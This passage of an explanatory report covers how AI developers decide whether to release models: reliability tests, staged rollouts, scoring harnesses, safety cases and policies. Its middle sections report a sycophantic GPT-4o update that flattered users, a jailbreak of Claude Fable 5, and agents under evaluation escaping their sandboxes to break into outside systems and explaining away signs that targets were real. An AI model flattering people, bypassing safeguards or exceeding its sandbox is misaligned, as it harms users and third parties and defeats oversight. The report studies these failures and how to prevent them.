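The third step is to freeze the rule, and the fourth is to test it on 375 cases that weren't used to choose it. The rule passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound is at least 76%. If it fails, the company can't adjust the cut-off and try again on the same cases, because they would no longer be an independent test. Picking the best of several benchmark runs causes the same problem.

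They tested 16 AI systems this way. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when working alone.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first 375 cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person, second 375 | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which it still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

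GPT-5.4 needed a person for 147 of the 375 cases and Sonnet 5 for 111. Sonnet 5 needed fewer because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In the half of the first 375 cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. An accuracy score doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, although that determines how many reviewers the company has to pay.

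GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for different reasons. GLM-5.2 would have sent only 10.9% of cases to a person, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound of that estimate was below the target, at 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no cut-off between them was good enough, so its rule sent every case to a person.

The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less exact than it looks. Chatrath and colleagues picked the pair because it illustrated their point, though before looking at the second set of cases. They also acknowledge that results at a single target are noisy, since a system with few confidence values may have to overshoot the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were correct, yet Qwen needed a person for 61.9% of cases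 and MiniMax for 33.9%.

No one reviewed the cases for this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever cases the rule sent, and this is the most important figure in the calculation. Reviewers may do worse, because the rule is designed to send them the cases that were hard for the agent, and because someone who sees the agent's answer first may just agree with it. The researchers cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

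These results assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right. If they got only 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still pass and GPT-5.4 would not, as the last row of the table shows. The assumption also limits reliability, because no rule can exceed 90% if the agent's accepted answers are less accurate than the reviewers' answers. At a target of 85%, the safety margin raises the requirement to 90%, and all 16 systems then needed a person for more than 90% of cases.

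A hospital would therefore have to measure its own reviewers before relying on such a result, and it would probably want a target well above 76%. READY is still a better guide to this decision than a leaderboard, because it ties the result to one job and one set of reviewers and requires the hospital to decide in advance how many mistakes it will accept. Like a benchmark score, the basic method counts every mistake equally, so the hospital would need an additional limit on mistakes that could injure someone.

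### What trials cost and how quickly they date

The first METR trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 in pay alone at $150 an hour. The biology trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and the organisers also had to run a laboratory. These studies, like Anthropic's trials with specialists, are too slow to repeat for every version of a model.

The cost keeps samples small, so chance can affect the results more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers who claim a new effect use a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown would not meet that threshold, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03.

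By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a protocol with volunteers, that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all and should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Detailed records such as chat logs and screen recordings are among the most useful results of the trials above. But a developer eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and a close description of a few volunteers can't show whether the model changed their chances of success.

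The harder problem is that a developer may replace the model several times in the months researchers need to recruit people, run the trial and publish. Participants in the biology trial gained access to two new models while it was still running. The size of an effect goes out of date quickly, as METR's second trial suggests. The reasons for the effect may last longer, because a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter will leave some out whichever model they use, unless it asks about them.

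## What limited release, public use and incidents show

Developers can release a model in steps and study what happens after each one, which lets them learn faster than they could from a trial. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this a gradual or staged release and gives OpenAI's GPT-2 as an example.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company said it was holding back the full model because it feared malicious uses, and would publish a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's later updates dealt mainly with fake news, extremist propaganda, spam and phishing.

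The small version had 124 million weights, or parameters. OpenAI published one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside research groups studied the full model before its release.

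Researchers at Cornell University asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one sample, 72% believed articles written with GPT-2 and 83% believed real ones from the New York Times, although a person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. In November, OpenAI reported that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version 6.72, and gave the small difference as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is sound for the final release, but it depends on the August version already being public, and OpenAI had released that version despite its own doubts.

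Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It could search for people discussing misuse or sharing code for it, but it had no record of what anyone did with a downloaded model. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

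Delaying the full release of GPT-2 offered less and less protection as other groups built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version. By November, other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI completed its release schedule partly to give later developers a complete example to study.

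GPT-2's limited release was more useful as a precedent than as a measurement of risk. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed precedents for handling high-stakes research and somebody had to create them.

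### Staging the audience instead of the model

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a different model available to everyone. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can instead give the same model to more people at each stage, so what the developer learns at one stage applies directly to the next.

A limited release usually starts with selected testers, who try the model on their own work and report problems. In an A/B test, software then randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version, and the developer compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. If the results look good, the developer begins a gradual rollout, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then all. The developer monitors the model throughout and can roll back to the previous version.

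Selected testers differ from the public and may depend on the developer's goodwill for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors might fear losing early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access, which would also bring in a wider range of uses, though not every use.

A gradual rollout limits the damage a new version can do before the developer notices a problem. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a new version fails badly in one in 10,000, and the developer needs two days to notice. In that time, about 2,000 conversations will go wrong if everyone has the new version, but only about 20 if 1% of users have it.

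Rare faults also take longer to appear with a small audience. At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 100,000 conversations a day. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-a-million failure. That takes 30 days at 1% of traffic and about seven hours at full release.

### What 50,000 conversations can reveal

If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* conversations fails is

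$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For a limited release with 50,000 conversations, this gives:

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will almost certainly happen during the test, but the developer will learn of it only if something records it. To find the chance of receiving at least one report, the developer replaces *p* with *rp* in the formula, where *r* is the share of failures that lead to a report. If one affected user in 100 complains, the chance of receiving any complaint about the one-in-10,000 failure is only 5%, the same as the chance that a one-in-a-million failure happens during the test.

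Average ratings are even less likely to reveal it. Suppose users give a thumbs-down in 1% of conversations with the old version, and the new version adds one per 10,000 conversations, raising the rate to 1.01%. With 50,000 conversations in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 percentage points, six times the size of the change. The developer would need over 15 million conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas someone who read the five bad conversations might see the problem at once.

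### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. This fault was common, so sample size was not the problem. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it alone. One rewarded the model during training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

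Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version would treat ordinary users.

| Evidence | Result | Why it did or didn't pick up the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | People may rate flattery highly |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | They noticed a change, but were more worried about tone and style |

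OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process yet. The company therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well and that users liked. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

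The testers were right, although they had not identified the fault. Lambert (2025) writes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release, and argues that AI researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. With so many measurements, it is easy to forget that they may all miss something important.

The A/B test was also less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to help judge the result. Better ratings would show that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for users.

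OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began the full rollback. The rollout was too quick to protect many people, because everyone had the new version before OpenAI understood the problem.

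Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said ChatGPT had insisted they were a divine messenger. These reports establish that such replies occurred, but nobody has published how often. The brief also describes severe cases from a New York Times investigation, but it does not connect all of them to this update.

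A test for sycophancy can be simple. OpenAI's public rules for its models already stated that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question. A tester could write several hundred pairs of requests, such as a neutral question about a business plan and the same question from someone who calls the plan brilliant, and count how often the model's assessment changes. That count would have quantified the testers' unease and let OpenAI compare the new model with the previous version.

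A tester's unease isn't necessarily reason enough to stop a launch. Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common, and wonders whether the new GPT-4o might have been a better assistant for most purposes other than personal reflection and debate. A reasonable rule would be to delay the launch until someone has designed and run a test for the tester's concern, since delaying an optional update by a few days does little harm.

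OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised that poor behaviour could block a release. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is better evidence that its practice has changed.

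### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI withdrew its update voluntarily, but Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

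According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

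Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, two governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were likely. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate any bypass, although this made the product less attractive to some of them. Without such records, a developer that learns of a bypass may be unable to tell whether anyone has used it.

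The Amazon finding therefore didn't contradict the pre-launch tests, but there was no agreement on how serious a bypass must be before a developer has to withdraw the model. Anthropic objected that if one narrow bypass were enough, no leading developer could release anything. The objection is fair if Anthropic's account of the evidence is complete, but the company wanted its product available again, and the government's letter gave no specific reasons.

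Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work without a jailbreak.

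To get Fable 5 back into use after an eighteen-day suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences many customers.

### Harm before a model is released

Two disclosures in July 2026 described models that harmed outsiders while their developers were still testing them. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. A rule that applied only to public launches would not have covered that model.

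OpenAI had run this evaluation without the safeguards of its public products, as is usual when testing capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in a software service that their test environment could reach. They also had a strong incentive to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. During earlier training, OpenAI had unintentionally reinforced the habit of probing systems for shortcuts.

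OpenAI was not running its monitoring on this evaluation. It had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make such behaviour over 100 times less frequent. An evaluation that removes safeguards to measure danger is therefore riskier to run than the finished product and needs at least as much supervision.

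An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of what happened in May depends on OpenAI.

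The agents took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, whose staff detected and stopped them. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run.

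The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

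Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that claim, and now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that the problem was this serious.

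Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It suspended external hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a new test that simulates the incident, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The improvement may not carry over to real networks, since the newer models attacked only after stating that they were in a simulation.

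Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, another law firm's note, cautions that two disclosures don't establish an industry-wide pattern. They do show that a developer needs a readiness check before internal use, with its own questions. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions must say "You should not access the internet" rather than that there is no access, so that the rule still applies if someone has left a connection open. A monitor must be able to end the run.

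### What observation cannot do

Monitoring a released model helps only if the developer can act on what it finds. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. The company could no longer choose when to publish the weights, or recall the leaked copies.

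Even a perfect rollback comes too late for the people whose experiences revealed the problem. For a fault such as an irritating tone, learning quickly may justify that. But public release is a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make weapons, because the first case could be a disaster. The worse and less reversible a possible harm is, the more of the evidence developers need before release, even if tests imitate real use imperfectly.

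Failures can also go unreported. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic would not have learned of them by waiting for complaints. Its own search then missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. After finding that one, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no others as serious, but this result depends on what the scan and Claude could recognise.

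Comparing two ways of finding failures gives a rough idea of how many escape both. Suppose a chatbot's monitor flags 40 bad conversations and users report 30, of which 12 are the same. The monitor caught 12 of the 30 that users reported, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all failures, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 were missed. The number missed is probably higher, because blatant failures are the most likely to appear in both lists, which inflates the estimate of the monitor's catch rate.

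The developer can also have people read a random sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on complaints. But the harm may happen after the conversation ends. Someone who stops taking medication because ChatGPT praised the idea may have given the reply a thumbs-up.

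## How the evidence is turned into a release decision

Some evidence arrives only after a release, so developers always decide with incomplete evidence. By launch day, a company may have forty benchmark scores, a red-team report, A/B test ratings and a memo from one worried tester. It must use them to decide whether to release the system, release it with conditions, or hold it back. It can add up the results, require a pass on each one separately, or write an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

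### Adding the results up

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes software that tests a business application and gives it a readiness score between 0 and 1. If $m_i$ is the result of measurement *i*, $w_i$ is its weight, and *P* is the set of measurements available for that run, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i m_i}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

The harness has three sets of weights, for companies that care most about cost, risk or speed. Suppose a shop uses the "risk-first" weights to compare its current refund agent with a new one. The agents' results in this example are invented.

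| Measurement | Weight | Current agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Company rules followed | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Answers match the source documents | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Right document found | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Speed | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Readiness score | | 0.86 | 0.88 |

If the pass mark is 0.85, both agents pass and the new one scores higher, although it breaks the shop's rules in 30% of cases. It would still pass if it broke them in 43% of cases. It also scores higher than the current agent under the other two sets of weights.

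The weights set how much of one kind of result makes up for another. Here, completing five percentage points more jobs makes up for breaking the rules three points more often. Maiorano chose that rate rather than finding it by experiment, but fixes the weights in advance and publishes them, which makes the choice visible. Maiorano also keeps the formula simple so that the people responsible for a product can adjust it.

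A missing measurement can also raise the score, because the formula leaves it out and divides by the remaining weights. If the shop never checks whether the new agent follows the rules, the agent's score rises from 0.88 to 0.94. The harness lists missing measurements next to the score, but someone who looks only at the score will miss them.

A weighted score is more useful for choosing between systems that are all acceptable. In one of Maiorano's tests, on finance questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.71 and the smaller, older GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.81. GPT-5.2's slowest replies took more than twice as long as GPT-4.1 mini's, and its answers stuck less closely to the documents it had found. A company that needs quick, well-sourced answers would want to know this before paying for the newer model.

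### Requiring each result to pass

Maiorano uses a gate as well as the score. A gate is a requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset, so a version that breaks the rules cannot pass, however high its score. If the shop requires an agent to follow its rules in at least 99% of cases, the new agent fails regardless of its speed.

To test the gate, Maiorano removed key safety instructions from an application that sorts customers' support tickets. The share of replies that complied with the rules fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected both versions. A weighted score would have fallen only modestly. Sorting tickets doesn't involve finding documents, so under the speed-first weights compliance with the rules counts for a sixth of the total, and a 97-point fall lowers the score by only 0.16.

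Gates suit harms that better performance cannot make up for, but a sound system can fail them by chance and an unsound one can pass. A sound system with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent gates has a 40% chance of failing at least one. If each version of an unsound system has a 20% chance of passing a gate, a developer that submits five versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. The READY method therefore forbids a second try on the same test cases.

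A pass also doesn't show the margin, so a system that follows the rules 99.1% of the time gets the same result as one that never breaks them. Maiorano's gates compare each version with the previous one, which catches sudden faults but can miss a slow decline. If a company tolerates a fall of one percentage point per release, its product could be 20 points worse after 20 releases without ever failing. Gates cover only what somebody thought to measure, and there was no gate for flattery when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.

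The cut-offs often have a weak justification. OpenAI based some of its biology thresholds on experts' test scores and others partly on experts' opinions. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, observed that companies' commitments to act at a given level of capability were often relatively vague and lacked extensive justification. He defended them as first attempts that companies could improve through use, because research good enough to justify exact limits could take decades. He suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it lists and resolves open questions.

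Revising release rules over time is sensible for mistakes a company can correct later, but less so for a rule that guards against an irreversible disaster. It also lets a company change a rule that has become inconvenient. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old rule and that its policy did contain broad thresholds for the fourth level. Changing a rule seven months before a launch is much better than changing it the same week, but the main version history didn't flag the change, and readers had to find it in a marked-up PDF.

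### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

The shop could claim that its refund agent, when it answers customers' emails, will lose at most £1,000 a month through unauthorised refunds. Its argument might run as follows:

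1. The shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month.
2. An ordinary program, separate from the agent, blocks every refund above £100.
3. The agent handled 3,000 realistic test requests without an unauthorised refund, so by the rule of three its failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.
4. It will therefore make at most about 10 such refunds a month, costing at most £1,000.

This case shows its assumptions more clearly than a score of 0.88 or a list of passed gates does, so a critic can see what to challenge. The test requests may not have included any from fraudsters, or the agent may be able to issue two refunds of £100 on the same order. The case also doesn't cover an agent that answers the telephone, so the shop would have to extend it before adding that service.

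Small doubts add up in such an argument. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions and the shop is 95% sure of each, it should be only 77% sure that all five are true. The case also needs a cut-off, which is now part of the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the method for developers of the most advanced models, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable, just as the shop decided that it could afford to lose £1,000.

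The greatest weakness of a safety case is that the person who writes the argument usually wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying. A safety case therefore needs a reader with the time, knowledge and authority to reject it.

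### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for the results. The proposal came after the Hugging Face break-in and addresses harm that a model could do before anyone considers releasing it.

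The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. They say developers should check training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, for flaws that would reward cheating. The programs that grade a model shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might then learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which they will stop. They should also use unfinished versions of the model to attack the sandboxes, keep the agents' records where nobody can alter them, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically.

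These are good precautions, and several correspond closely to faults that OpenAI had found in its own work. But they only list practices. A safety case would also need a claim about how much risk remains once a developer has followed them all, and evidence for that claim. The aviation software standard has the same gap between good practice and a demonstrated result. The guidelines also exclude internal and external deployment, so they would not have settled whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ready for customers. OpenAI extended the idea to these later stages in its November account of its risk management.

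### What developers' own policies require

The large developers' policies mostly require a model to meet set conditions before development or release can proceed, though the newer versions leave more room for argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compared say when to halt development or deployment if safeguards are insufficient. They also call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities, and they allow the policies to be revised as the companies learn more.

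| | Condition for release | Who decides | Exception or condition concerning competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment; a model at Critical needs them during development too | Leadership, on the advice of a safety group; a board committee oversees | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
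| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 (2026) | An overall judgement of risk, which the company explains in published risk reports | Leadership; the board and an independent trust have a role in high-risk cases | Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | A model that reaches a critical capability level needs a review of its safety case before external launch | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

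*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, is one source for who decides. In all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect board members, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which gives it some independence.

OpenAI's framework is the closest of the three to a set of fixed gates, and it worked roughly as written when OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra after a finding of Critical. But OpenAI was already revising it by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the rewrite began after Astra neared the Critical level, and that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

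Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its earlier policy would have required it to stop training at a certain point unless it could be confident of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that version 3.0 of the policy replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

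The competitor clauses have some merit. If a rival already offers the public a model that can find security flaws, with weak safeguards, withholding an equally able model protects hardly anyone. But the clauses are dangerous because several companies can use this argument at once. If each relaxes its rules to match the least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for the whole industry. OpenAI's clause provides some protection against this by requiring the company to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

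Anthropic's condition is harder to check, since outsiders don't know how good its rivals' unreleased models are. It also excuses the company from pausing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

### How Waymo approves new driving software

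Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faces a similar decision each time it changes its software, and it has published more about its method than most AI developers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describe how the company's engineers combine several kinds of evidence, including simulated driving, staged tests on closed tracks, driving on public roads and analysis of possible hazards.

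The criteria cover different ways a self-driving car can fail. Reviewers look at the predicted risk of collisions, the car's ability to avoid crashes that others cause, its compliance with traffic rules, its cybersecurity, and how often it gets stuck and blocks the road. The last criterion matters because a very cautious car could do well on collisions by hardly moving. Reviewers consider the results together and use judgement about what remains uncertain, so a good average is not enough for a new version to be approved.

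Some of Waymo's cut-offs have a firmer basis than those of AI developers. Its collision-avoidance tests compare the software with a model of a human driver who is never drunk or tired and always watches the road, and human crash rates provide another comparison. A chatbot that discusses medication, debts and divorce has no equally obvious human comparison, because no single person does the same job for millions of people.

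Waymo also decides in advance which streets, speeds and weather conditions its cars will handle, and can expand them one at a time. A company can limit an airline booking agent in the same way, but this works much less well for a general-purpose assistant, because customers keep finding new uses for it. Developers of both can still adopt Waymo's practice of reviewing every software version against several criteria for a named setting, and repeating the review when the software or the setting changes. Technology readiness levels also concern a particular use, but they describe how mature a technology is, while Waymo assesses how much risk remains.

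### How medicines reach the public

Medicines reach the public through trials of increasing size. In phase 1, researchers typically give a new drug to 20 to 100 people to learn about its safety and the right dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to several hundred people who have the illness. Phase 3 compares the drug with another treatment or a placebo in several hundred to several thousand patients. The regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated illness, and companies continue to study side effects once the drug is on sale.

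Even a large phase 3 trial misses rare effects. If 3,000 people take a drug, a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at all. Regulators still approve drugs because a known benefit can justify a small unknown risk, and because they can restrict or withdraw a drug later.

Several parts of this method would suit AI. Before a trial begins, researchers register what they will count as success, so a company can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. They expose more people only as the evidence grows. Most importantly, someone other than the manufacturer can refuse approval.

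Other parts of the comparison with drug trials fit badly. A drug stays the same molecule from phase 1 to phase 3, but an AI developer may replace its model before a trial ends. Some users will also attack a model's safeguards, whereas patients rarely try to make a drug more dangerous. And while a drug mainly harms the people who take it, a model that helps one user break into a hospital's computers harms people who never agreed to the risk. A regulator would need faster tests and rules for deciding which updates require a new review, because copying the phases exactly would mean approving obsolete models.

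Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that frontier models, like cars, aircraft and drugs, should undergo rigorous testing and auditing. He also argued that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards.

### What the law requires before release

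No general US law gives a regulator the power over AI models that drug regulators have over medicines. Existing rules mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report what goes wrong.

The European Union comes closest to setting a condition for release. Its *AI Act* imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its *Code of Practice* is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess severe risks, release the model only if it judges them acceptable, and normally send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question them, but it doesn't approve each model in advance.

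California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

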